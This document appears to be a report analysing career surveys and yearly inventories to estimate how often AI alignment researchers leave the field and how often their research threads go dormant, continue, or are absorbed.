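# Researcher turnover and abandoned research threads in AI alignment

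## What it means for a research thread to be abandoned

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want, including future systems more capable than today's. It is part of AI safety, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) defined as technical work to keep future AI systems from having large, unintended bad effects on the world. Some alignment researchers train and test current language models. Some study the internals of trained models to find out how they compute their answers, which is called interpretability. Others do mostly theoretical work on what an idealised agent would do and why it might resist correction.

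People in the field disagree about which work counts as alignment research. In *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post, two safety researchers argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and that most of the safety community does indirect work such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. One commenter put the number doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, because the commenter also counted people who make present-day models more honest or easier to supervise. The definition affects counts of who stays, since a theorist who takes a job training honest chatbots has left alignment under the narrow definition but has only changed topic under the broad one. The broad definition suits a study of turnover better because it separates changes of topic from changes of career.

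Much alignment research has never passed through a journal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. Most academics long regarded the subject as fringe, and researchers began publishing on their own sites, the discussion site LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now do a large share of the research, alongside nonprofits, university groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but a great deal of it has appeared on the forums. Kirchner and colleagues collected the literature for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) and found 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers on the preprint server arXiv. Theory was mostly on the forum,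 applied work was mostly in preprints, and a typical forum post had one author or a few. Other work was kept in semi-public notes and on chat servers.

Many of those authors lived on small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports much of this work, paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The average grant was about $37,000, though some of the money went to other causes. In the fund's next report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described one recipient, Logan Smith, who had received $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith's team produced well-regarded interpretability results on that money. Six-month grants are still an odd way to fund research that might take a decade, since the researcher has to reapply twice a year.

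### Threads, agendas and maintainers

A research thread is a series of posts, papers or experiments on one question, in which later work builds on earlier work. One example is the work on activation addition, in which researchers changed a language model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal activity while it ran. They described this in forum posts, which followed earlier posts on a small network that solves mazes. The Long-Term Future Fund then paid $40,000 for Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to work with outside writers on versions for academic readers, which led to two preprints.

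An agenda is larger than a thread. It is a stated programme of research problems, with a reason for thinking that solving them would help align AI, and it may contain several threads. In their yearly inventory, Arb Research use "research agenda" more loosely, for work that shares methods, aims or merely a social circle, and they note how much agendas differ in coherence. They range from Anthropic's tightly organised work on the circuits inside neural networks to the enormous, leaderless effort to improve models by adjusting their outputs. The risk of abandonment lies with agendas that depend on one or two people, since no single resignation could end a leaderless effort.

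A maintainer keeps a research thread going by extending it, answering criticism, correcting errors and bringing in newcomers. Many maintainers have been independent researchers, who do alignment work on grants, donations or savings, without an employer that supports it. Others have an institutional home, an organisation that pays for the thread and could appoint someone new if the maintainer left, though it may prefer to spend the salary on something else.

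Researcher retention can mean two things, and the two can differ widely. Field retention is the share of people still working on AI safety after a given time. Thread retention is the share still working on the same thread, so it can never be higher than field retention. Suppose ten people start on ten threads, and three years later eight still work in AI safety but only three are on their original thread. Field retention is 80% and thread retention is 30%, so readers of a survey that reports only field retention could overestimate how many people stayed with their threads.

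A researcher can leave a thread without leaving the field, as Alex Turner may have done. Turner helped to develop shard theory, which holds that a trained agent's behaviour comes from many small influences that different situations trigger, and also worked on activation addition. Arb Research now list Turner at Google DeepMind, with a paper on steering the company's Gemini models among the outputs. The steering work looks like a continuation of activation addition, but its connection to shard theory is looser, so someone counting strictly might record that Turner has left shard theory.

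### How a departure ends a thread

The most useful account of what is lost when someone leaves comes from software. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. Programmers who have this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify its design, and judge how best to change it to meet new demands. Naur thought this knowledge necessarily goes beyond anything they write down.

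His main case concerned a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. A second group wanted to extend the compiler, which another group had built, to handle a larger language. The second group received the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have wrecked the design. The original builders immediately spotted these problems and suggested simple alternatives. Years later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

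According to Naur, a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves. It may keep running and giving useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called it strictly impossible to re-establish the theory from documentation alone.

Naur's account of programs applies only partly to research. He based it on a couple of cases, from his own experience or from people close to the work. Papers also differ from program documentation because they are written to convince strangers, and a patient reader can check a published proof without meeting the person who proved it. The comparison holds better for the reasons behind a definition or the sense of which problem to try next, and young alignment threads consist largely of these.

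When an independent researcher who has spent three years posting about one question takes a job elsewhere, knowledge of what failed is lost first. The posts record the approaches that worked or half worked, but much of the rest was never written down. People in a hurry don't want to spend time writing up dead ends. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel they "can't be standing around writing". Unfinished drafts are lost next, because they sit in private documents that a successor cannot search for, and often only their author could tell which ones are worth finishing.

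When a thread is abandoned, its maintainer is no longer there to answer objections. An active maintainer would have replied within days, perhaps with a correction. Outsiders can defend the thread, but they lack the standing to concede a point or restate what the author meant, and readers may take the maintainer's silence as a sign that the objection is right. The funding disappears too. When someone funded by a personal stipend leaves, there is no vacancy to fill, so nobody advertises for a replacement and no manager has to explain why the work stopped.

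A thread ends when newcomers sensibly choose a fresh question over continuing the old work. Continuing it means months of reading with nobody to ask, for results that will count as a footnote to someone else's idea. A fresh question gives quicker results and clearer credit. Forums also lack a referee who can insist that a new post build on the old ones. Arb Research's 2023 inventory described a field with "nearly no ratchet". Academics who study language have complained, as Transformer reported, that newcomers to interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods.

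A research thread is abandoned gradually, and for some time a few conversations could prevent it. Naur's second group got its compiler to work because it could still ask the builders questions. A handover, the deliberate transfer of a thread, codebase or archive to a new maintainer, also depends on the old maintainer still remembering the details and answering messages.

### Six outcomes

Abandonment is one of several possible outcomes for a research thread after a researcher leaves. The table lists six outcomes and the observation that would identify each.

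| Outcome | Observation |
|---|---|
| Continued by others | People other than the original maintainer publish work on the same question that builds on the thread's results. |
| Carried along by its author | The author publishes further work on the same question from a new post. |
| Absorbed | Another line of work uses the thread's ideas, often under a new name, and citations or shared authors connect the two. |
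| Dormant | Nobody has published new work for at least a year, and nobody has announced an end. |
| Closed by decision | The maintainer or the institutional home states that the work has stopped. |
| Revived | After a dormant period or a closure, someone publishes new work that takes up the earlier results. |

Dormancy is the hardest to establish because the evidence for it is an absence of visible work. Arb Research keep one list of organisations that are otherwise active but had no public technical safety output during the year, and a separate "Graveyard" for work known to be inactive. Their *Methodology* page explains that for most of these entries they also asked people involved whether they had missed anything. This is better than searching alone, but it cannot detect private work. According to Transformer, companies including OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their rules on what staff could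 publish from around 2022, so an author may join a company and continue a thread there without publishing. A year is also a short time for theoretical work, and two years without output would be much stronger evidence.

Closure leaves a clearer record, as when MIRI closed its agent foundations team. Sparse autoencoders are another example. They split a model's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret. In 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from applying them to practical tasks, and announced that the team would give the research lower priority. That closed, or at least shrank, one team's work. Other groups had their own work on sparse autoencoders, so the same technique can have different outcomes in different groups at the same time.

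When researchers move, it can be unclear whether they have carried a thread with them, as with sparse autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues believed, but were not certain, that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers whom the Long-Term Future Fund had paid to study the technique, so that they could continue their interpretability work there. Anthropic had also published similar research at around the same time. A senior figure in technical safety who read a draft of the report objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, because only it gave enough evidence for others to extend. If that is right, later work on the technique draws little on the independent thread, even if the people who worked on it joined Anthropic. Calling a thread absorbed or continued requires evidence that later researchers used it, not just that a later paper contains similar ideas. Likewise,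 reinventing an old idea without knowing of it does not count as reviving a thread.

### Which came first, the departure or the failure

A research thread that stops when its maintainer leaves may already have been failing. Researchers often know before anyone else that an idea isn't working, and someone who has stopped getting results has good reason to take another job. In that case the failing work prompted the departure, and a successor would not have been able to make the idea work either.

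Outside changes can also affect both whether a researcher leaves and whether someone else takes over the work. One participant in the *PSA* discussion held that theoretical alignment is in a slump because it is hard to see how it fits with today's large language models. Another replied that the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work fits them well enough and is simply ambitious. If the slump is real, the shift towards language models would make a theorist more likely to leave and a newcomer less likely to take over, so the departure itself might explain little of the loss.

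DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders shows that a research thread can stop without anyone leaving. Smith stayed and went on to publish on detecting deception in AI systems. If Smith had resigned the month the work stopped, it would have looked like a clear case of turnover ending a thread.

Dates can help show whether turnover ended a thread. If output had been falling for a year before the maintainer left, the thread was probably already ending, whereas a thread that stops during a productive period is more likely to be a real loss. Reasons that a maintainer published before having another offer deserve more trust than reasons given afterwards, when the maintainer has a new job to justify. Comparing similar threads whose maintainers stayed also helps. If those stopped too, turnover was probably not the cause.

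The best evidence would come from people who left for reasons unrelated to the research, such as illness. Funding cuts mostly don't qualify. Zhang and colleagues described how the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022 and several more times until the bar peaked around September 2023. A fund that raises its bar first refuses the proposals it finds least promising, so the people who lose their stipends are disproportionately those whose threads already looked weak to the fund's managers.

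## Career surveys: how long alignment researchers stay

Most of the evidence on how long people stay in alignment research comes from training programmes that followed up their own alumni. The programmes mainly want to know whether they are turning newcomers into researchers, so they ask what alumni are doing now. Usually between 60% and 90% of those who respond are still working in AI safety, but not everyone responds, so the true share may be lower.

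It is often unclear how many people answered these surveys. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had compared its alumni with rejected applicants. Some of the highest figures came with the least explanation. LASR Labs claimed only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gave its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations.

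### The route from fellowship to job

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, has published more than most programs about what its fellows do afterward. In early 2024 its fellows spent ten weeks on a project with a mentor and could then apply for a four-month extension. They needed the mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, which generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Of the 50 who applied, 36 got in. Almost all of them wanted to continue research that had only just started to progress.

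This route has since become longer and better funded. MATS now runs a 12-week programme and pays for extensions of six to twelve months, which about three quarters of fellows take up. Someone who finishes the programme may therefore spend another year on temporary funding before looking for a job.

One researcher, commenting on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, described leaving a job and studying for four months while working on a project at the camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams. The researcher then did two stages of MATS and about a year of independent research, and had eight and a half months of funding left. A follow-up at any point in that period would have correctly counted this person as working on AI safety, but it would not have shown much about whether they would stay after the funding ran out.

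Others go from one fellowship to another. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, for which Chris Clay compiled 647 profiles of fellows, found that 11% had later done another fellowship. Among fellows of ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, the figure was 20%. Clay thought this inefficient, but a commenter compared it to students doing several internships before they graduate, which seems fair. A second fellowship often means a new mentor, and probably a new research question.

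### What MATS alumni reported

The best-documented survey covers the first four MATS programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. In early to mid 2024, 72 of about 157 alumni (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (control means keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned). Another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently, bringing the total to 78%.

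More than a third of the people in that 78% were independent, so they had no employer who could appoint a successor. This matters at least as much as the total for whether research threads survive. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and had found short grants too stressful.

The boundaries between the categories are unclear. MATS quoted one respondent who had returned to a PhD and was trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into its subject, and another who was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics but thought about alignment in their spare time. Either could have been misclassified, depending on which box they ticked.

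One respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, research that makes AI systems more powerful. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then corrected it because some of the people counted had finished the programme or answered the survey too late. It still listed the three alumni from the right cohorts who had chosen that category, including those who answered late. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a language model. Another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third was at an incubator for startups meant to improve AI safety. It is hard to say how many of the three had left alignment.

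In the third quarter of 2025, MATS ran a larger survey, which 123 alumni answered. They came from cohorts up to summer 2025, and the most recent cohorts were heavily represented. MATS gave no response rate, but 123 is about 28% of the 446 fellows it counted a few months later. It warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treated the results as an upper bound.

The results are also inconsistent. In its written summary, MATS put the share working at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort. In its table, which covers 106 of the respondents, the share is 83–100% depending on the cohort, and about 95% overall. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at a frontier lab (one of the companies building the most advanced AI) and 94% of them as working at an AI safety organisation. The categories may overlap,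 but a coding error seems at least as likely. The 2024 survey is still the better guide, although it is smaller and older.

MATS now advertises that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In a notice about its summer 2026 programme, it limited that claim to people who graduated before 2025, which usefully leaves out fellows who had only just finished and might still have been on extension funding. The figure would be more useful if MATS explained how it was calculated. In 2024, MATS staff said they were separately looking up where each alumnus had ended up, mostly from public information, and the 80% may come from that search.

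### After the extension

The most worrying figures come from the fellows who took the 2024 extension. About five months after it ended, MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 by survey or interview. Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some work related to it, and three had no job or other paid position.

| Situation about five months later | Share of 18 people |
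|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% |
| PhD | 22% |
| No paid position | 17% |
| Technical safety organisation | 6% (17% elsewhere in the same report) |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% |

MATS gave two figures for jobs at organisations, 6% and about 17%, perhaps because it used a broader definition for one of them. The sample is small, and the figures differ by only two people (one versus three).

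Most of the fellows had wanted something else. In a separate survey near the end of the extension, about 43% of the 16 respondents named a job at an existing safety organisation as their first choice. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did so, though one person got a technical job outside safety at such a lab. Going back to university looked easier, and two people whose first choice was a PhD were doing one.

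MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of positions and partly to weak backup plans. This suggests that some people leave alignment without ever deciding to give up their research. They finish a project, can't find anyone to pay for the next one, and after a few months take whatever job is available. Five months is too soon to know how many of these 18 did that, and some of the independent researchers may since have found jobs.

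It is also hard to know whether later cohorts will have similar outcomes, because their funding is changing. MATS now pays for extensions itself, and EA Funds is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many of these fellows, with a Transformative AI Fund.

### Following people without asking them

Researchers can avoid survey bias by checking public profiles instead. Clay did this for people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that around 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

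This is the largest dataset of its kind, but Clay called the career figures "directional". They came from a quick exercise that relied on AI tools to extract the data and on personal judgement about whether each job counted as AI safety. The profiles also included people still doing their fellowships, who had had little chance to leave the field.

Looking people up misses some of them, just as surveys do. Clay could find only alumni who had listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimated that these were a third to a half of the total. For MATS, Clay found 218 profiles, while the programme claimed 446 fellows. A commenter suggested that the missing people might have left the field and stopped mentioning the fellowship, or might have become senior enough to drop it from their profiles, and thought the first more likely. If so, 80% is too high. Nobody has checked a sample of the missing people,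 which would settle the question with fairly little effort.

*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) used both methods. The camp's organisers commissioned it from Arb Research, whose directors had attended the camp. Twenty-four people answered the survey, about 10% of everyone who had ever taken part in the camp. Seventeen of them worked in AI safety or had a side project in it, one had left the field, and one was still hoping to enter it. Counting side projects makes this definition much looser than the one MATS used in 2024, since it includes people who work full-time in another field.

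Because the response was poor, Holton and Yagudin also traced all 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They found written work on AI or AI safety, including forum posts, by 67 of them. Excluding camp projects and follow-on work, 21 had first published on these subjects after the camp. After removing people with earlier research experience in related fields, they counted eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

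Tracing everyone is the right approach, but these figures measure entry into the field. A participant who published one paper and then left for good would look the same as one who was still publishing. Holton and Yagudin wanted to know how many researchers the camp had created, so a first publication was a reasonable test. Looking up the most recent publication of each of the same 101 people could show how many had stopped publishing.

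### Independent grantees

The closest thing to an outcome study for people on individual grants is older and measures how their projects went, not how long they stayed in the field. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, at least two years after the money went out. Sempere left out five more because of possible conflicts of interest. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to judge whether each project had gone as well as the fund might have expected.

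| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. Not all of them paid for research. One supported Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment, and another a community centre in Moscow. The ratings also don't measure retention, because a researcher can leave the field after a successful project, or stay and try something better after a failed one.

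The six grants in the last row are the most relevant to abandoned work. They received more than a third of the money, and a search turned up almost nothing about them. Sempere first thought they had failed, but after following up on some of them, found that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Anyone who counts abandoned threads by searching the web without also contacting people will make the same mistake.

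Sempere assessed each grant but shared the assessments only with some of the fund's managers, because publishing them might have hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and some of the assessments were speculative. These are good reasons, and they probably partly explain why there is so little public information about individual careers in a field where many people know each other.

### How much the missing answers matter

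The simplest way to account for non-response is to calculate the result twice, first assuming that all non-respondents left the field and then that they all stayed. In the 2024 MATS survey, 46% of alumni responded, and 78% of those were still doing alignment work. If all the non-respondents had left, the true figure would be 0.46 × 0.78, or about 36%. If they had all stayed, it would be 36% plus the 54% who didn't respond, or about 90%.

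It is implausible that all the alumni who didn't respond stayed in the field, or that none did. Some were surely busy at safety organisations and ignored the email, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a form about it. If non-respondents stayed at half the rate of respondents, about 57% of all alumni would have stayed. For the overall figure to reach 70%, about 63% of non-respondents would have to have stayed.

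The same calculation for the other follow-ups gives a range nearly as wide for the MATS extension and wider ones for the rest.

| Follow-up | Share reached | Counted as staying | Result | Range if all the missing left or stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 46% | Alignment work, employed or independent | 78% | 36–90% |
| MATS extension, 2024 | 50% | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% | 31–81% |
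| Clay's profiles | 33–50% (estimate) | Clay's judgement of the job | About 80% | 27–93% |
| AI Safety Camp survey | About 10% | Work or a side project in AI safety | 71% | 7–97% |

The agreement between MATS's 78% and Clay's 80% is weaker support than it looks, though Clay found it encouraging that the average fellowship was in line with MATS. About a third of Clay's profiles came from MATS, and both methods probably miss people who have drifted away, so both figures could easily be wrong in the same direction.

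Fellowship alumni may also be more committed than other alignment researchers. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters pointed out that people that motivated might well have entered the field without the programme. They might also be slower to leave it, so even a perfect survey of alumni could overstate how long alignment researchers in general stay.

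### From people to threads

Suppose that 78% of researchers remain in the field after two years and that they leave at a constant rate. The share remaining after t years is then 0.78^(t/2), which is about 88% after one year and 54% after five. So if a research thread depends on one person, the chance that they will still be in AI safety five years later is a little better than even.

A second maintainer makes it much more likely that someone remains after five years. If the two leave independently, the chance that both have gone by then is 0.46 × 0.46, or about 0.21, so the chance that at least one remains is about 0.79. With three maintainers, it would be about 0.90.

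The weakest assumption behind these numbers is probably the two-year period. When MATS ran its survey, the earliest cohort had finished about two years before and the latest less than a year before. If 78% were the figure after one year, 29% of researchers would remain after five. Non-response matters just as much. With the two-year period unchanged, the bounds of 36% and 90% give a five-year figure between 8% and 77%.

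The constant rate may instead underestimate how many researchers stay. People who are new to a field probably leave fastest when their first grant ends, and those who remain after that may stay for a long time. In that case, most of the losses would come in the first two years, and more than 54% of researchers would remain after five.

Two people on the same thread also probably don't leave independently of each other. They often share a grant, so they lose it together, and a company that hires one may well hire both. If they always left at the same time, the second maintainer would add nothing and the probability would fall back to 0.54. A funder who wanted to protect a thread would do better to support two people in different places than two on one grant.

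These figures measure field retention. Thread retention must be lower, because it is 0.54 multiplied by the share of remaining researchers who haven't changed topic. Nobody has measured that share. If, for illustration, one in five remaining researchers changed topic each year, about a third of those still in the field after five years would be working on their original question. The probability that a thread with one maintainer is still maintained would then drop from 0.54 to about 0.18. With two independent maintainers, it would be about 0.32.

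One in five may be too high for established researchers, but it doesn't seem high for recent fellows. In the plans that MATS quoted in 2024, one respondent intended to finish a current project and then choose between technical research and less direct work, such as grantmaking. Another was considering moving into AI governance. A third had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quick ones, preferably those connected to other people's work, so that the results wouldn't slip "into oblivion". All three could have stayed in AI safety for decades without continuing their MATS work.

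A research thread can continue after its maintainer leaves if someone else takes it over. The calculation omits these successors because none of the follow-ups counted them.

### Longer periods and research topics

Few of these studies could have followed people for five years, because few people had been in the field that long. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, so at least 700 of the 2025 positions were new within three years. The first MATS cohort finished in early 2022 and won't reach five years until early 2027. AI Safety Camp goes back to 2018, so its first participants would be the obvious people to trace now, but Holton and Yagudin left them out of their tracking because they wanted camps with a similar format.

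Better studies of field retention would be fairly easy to run. Thomas-Walters proposed comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed, using public sources to check who was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. Programmes already have the application scores, although they would need consent or another legal basis to use them this way. Cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. In the discussion, one commenter recommended following people for three to five years. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that even 6 to 18 months was a long time to wait for results when advanced AI might be only a few years away. He also said that Coefficient Giving, a major funder, had investigated MATS's impact in detail but never published the results, so better figures may already exist.

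Measuring how long researchers stay with a research thread would require a different kind of record. The Alignment Forum is a promising source because its posts show who was working on what, and when. There appears to be no published count of how long authors keep posting there, but much of the raw material exists. Kirchner and colleagues had collected more than 2,000 of the forum's posts by 2022. A count would have to allow for recent authors who haven't had time to stop, and for people who continue their research privately after joining a company. It would still give a rough idea of how often someone's second year of posts continues the work of the first.

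The alumni surveys could measure this more directly by including a question about what people worked on during the fellowship and whether they, or anyone else, still work on it. None of the published results include responses to such a question. MATS came across one case by accident while reviewing its 2024 extension. Some new fellows were extending a previous fellow's research, but at first they didn't know about that person and nobody had introduced them. MATS estimated that an early conversation could have saved them several weeks. It thought a research manager could make such introductions among the projects they supervised, but that this would be difficult across whole cohorts.

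## Repeated inventories of alignment agendas

Alumni surveys record whether people stayed in the field, but not what they worked on. The best public record of topics is a yearly inventory of technical AI safety research. It began as a volunteer project in 2023, and Arb Research now publishes it. For most agendas, it gives a short description, some of the people involved, recent outputs and a rough estimate of staffing. Looking up the same agenda in 2023, 2024 and 2025 can show whether anyone was still working on it.

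The compilers call their inventories "shallow reviews" because they aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. That is enough time to find out whether an agenda has produced anything, but not to judge the quality of the work.

### How the compilers built each edition

To be included in the 2023 edition, an agenda only had to be known to one of the compilers and to have had at least one person working on it recently. The compilers used public documents and private correspondence. Manifund's *shallow review of ai safety 2024*, a fundraising page for the next edition, says they also checked their descriptions with a couple of dozen researchers. The compilers still expected the list to contain more than ten inaccurate claims. This edition is a good starting point for studying abandonment because its low bar let in projects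 that consisted of one person and a small grant.

The staffing estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. Many are marked with question marks, and some people appear to be counted twice. The 2023 edition listed activation engineering, the wider field around activation addition, under both interpretability and model editing. It gave the same outputs in both places but estimated about 15 staff in one and 20 in the other. The 2024 edition mostly used ranges such as 1–10, so a team could shrink from four people to two without its estimate changing.

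*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) started from the previous year's list and set aside agendas without public outputs. Its compilers also searched conferences and arXiv, collected every Alignment Forum post, and reviewed the top 100 by readers' votes and novelty. They described their inclusion criterion as "vibes". They acknowledged that listing agendas leaves out exploratory research that has no manifesto, so a thread dropped after a few posts would probably not have made the list.

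The 2025 search was much wider. Arb Research collected more than 3,000 links, filtered them with a language model, and then went through the results by hand. The finished edition had about 800 links, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb put the field's growth at around 20% a year, so most of the increase must have come from the wider search. An agenda's disappearance from the 2025 edition is therefore stronger evidence that work on it stopped than a disappearance in 2024 would be, but an agenda that first appears in 2025 may be several years old.

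### Sixteen entries from the 2023 list

The sample and classification below are this report's own, not Arb Research's. The sample includes all five entries that the 2023 compilers estimated at one full-time person and all four theory entries with a single named researcher. One entry belongs to both groups. The rest of the sample is four small-group projects and four larger efforts, chosen by hand for comparison. Cadenza, one of the small groups, had no entry of its own in 2023, but the compilers named it under activation engineering.

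Each entry has one of the six outcomes defined earlier, with some adjustments. "Carried along by its author" here includes threads whose authors never changed jobs. "Dormant" includes topics that dropped out of later editions without an announced end, which is weaker evidence of dormancy than checking each author's publications. In 2025 Arb Research replaced many organisation headings with topic headings, so two organisations that lost their headings keep their 2024 outcome. Outcomes are as of 30 November 2025, when the third edition's coverage ends, and threads may have stopped or revived during 2026.

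| Entry in 2023 | Staff in 2023 | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm interpretability (Victor Levoso) | 1 | No active entry | No heading | Dormant |
| Social-instinct AGI (Steve Byrnes) | 1 | Omitted, then restored | Renamed, 6 outputs | Carried along |
| Boundaries (Chris Lakin and others) | 1 | 0.5 staff | No heading | Dormant |
| Performative prediction (Rubi Hudson) | 1 | No active entry | No heading | Dormant |
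| Provably safe systems (Steve Omohundro, Max Tegmark) | 1? | Merged into guaranteed safe AI | 5 outputs, under the merged heading | Absorbed |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Vanessa Kosoy) | 2 | 3 staff | 6 outputs | Carried along |
| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth) | 2? | 1–10 staff | 10 outputs | Carried along |
| QACI (Tamsin Leake) | 3? | 1–10 staff | No public output | Dormant |
| Cadenza | 3 (2024 estimate) | 3 staff | Named under lie detection | Carried along |
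| Alignment of Complex Systems: language model interactions | 4 | Known to be inactive | No heading | Dormant |
| Alignment of Complex Systems: hierarchical agency | 4 | 1–10 staff | Under theory for multiple AIs | Absorbed |
| Leap | 5 | 1–10 staff | No heading | Carried along, to 2024 |
| Control evaluations (Redwood Research) | 10? | 9 staff | 22 outputs | Continued by others |
| Cognitive emulation (Conjecture) | 11? | 1–10 staff | No public output | Dormant |
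| EleutherAI interpretability | About 12, plus volunteers | 6 staff | No heading | Continued by others, to 2024 |
| Activation engineering | 15–20 | 10 or more | 15 outputs | Continued by others |

Ten of the sixteen entries continued in some form, and six became dormant.

| Team size in 2023 | Entries | Continued by others | Carried along | Absorbed | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
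| 2–5 people | 7 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 or more | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 16 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

None of the sixteen entries clearly fits "closed by decision" or "revived". Three of the five one-person entries became dormant, compared with three of the eleven larger ones. We would expect this pattern if threads depend on individuals, but the sample is tiny. If Leap and EleutherAI's interpretability work both stopped in 2025, five of the eleven larger entries would count as dormant, and most of the difference would disappear.

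### One-person entries

The three dormant one-person entries all had small budgets. Levoso had $86,000 to test whether a particular Google model really learned by trial and error while running or only appeared to. Hudson had $33,200 to work on preventing an AI system from influencing events to make its predictions come true. The boundaries project, an attempt to define mathematically what separates an agent from its surroundings, had less than $100,000 from a private donor and the Foresight Institute.

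Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and whether AI could have something similar, had funding from the Astera Institute in both 2023 and 2024. This steady support may well have helped the agenda continue, but Byrnes had also kept working on it through several earlier versions, so unusual persistence would explain why it continued about as well.

The boundaries work seems to have faded gradually. Its estimated staffing fell from one person to half a person in 2024, when Lakin's posts were the only output listed, and it had no heading in the 2025 inventory. Because the project was already shrinking before 2025, it is a weaker example of turnover ending a thread than a sudden stop would be.

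The provably safe systems entry had a better outcome. Omohundro and Tegmark wanted AI systems to supply proofs that their recommended actions were safe. The 2023 compilers hoped this work would merge with a similar programme led by David Dalrymple, and by 2024 they listed the two together as guaranteed safe AI, with between 10 and 50 staff and more than $10 million in announced funding. The provably safe systems agenda had previously had staffing of about one person, but the combined agenda could probably continue if any single researcher left. The 2025 list still included Omohundro and Tegmark.

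### Theory entries with one name

Of the four theory entries with a single named researcher, two continued and two became dormant. Kosoy is still developing a mathematical theory of agents and of what it would mean for one to be aligned with another, and Wentworth is still studying whether different minds tend to learn the same concepts. The dormant entries were Hudson's project and QACI, Leake's attempt to write down a goal for AI entirely in mathematics.

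Both surviving agendas attracted more people. The inventories listed one person for the learning-theoretic agenda in 2023, two in 2024 and three in 2025, while natural abstractions went from one to five. This growth is consistent with a second maintainer protecting a thread, but also with promising agendas attracting collaborators. QACI also gained a second person, Julia Persson, but still had no public output the following year. Arb Research described the organisation behind it as otherwise active, so the work may have continued in private.

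### Groups and larger agendas

A group can drop a thread without losing the people behind it. Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak appeared in both of the 2023 entries for the Alignment of Complex Systems group. One covered how language models interact with each other, and the other how smaller agents combine into larger ones. The 2024 inventory listed the first as inactive, while the second was still producing papers. The 2025 inventory listed Kulveit and the group under theory for aligning multiple AIs. That topic is close enough to both threads that the inactive one could defensibly be labeled "absorbed" as well.

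Cadenza survived by switching from finding concepts inside models to detecting when a model is being dishonest. It was developing methods for this by 2024, when it had no announced funding and relied on volunteers and its members' own money. Walter Laurito was among the names in all three editions. Detecting dishonesty uses much of the same knowledge about a model's internals, so "carried along" seems fair, but someone counting strictly could say that Cadenza had abandoned its original question.

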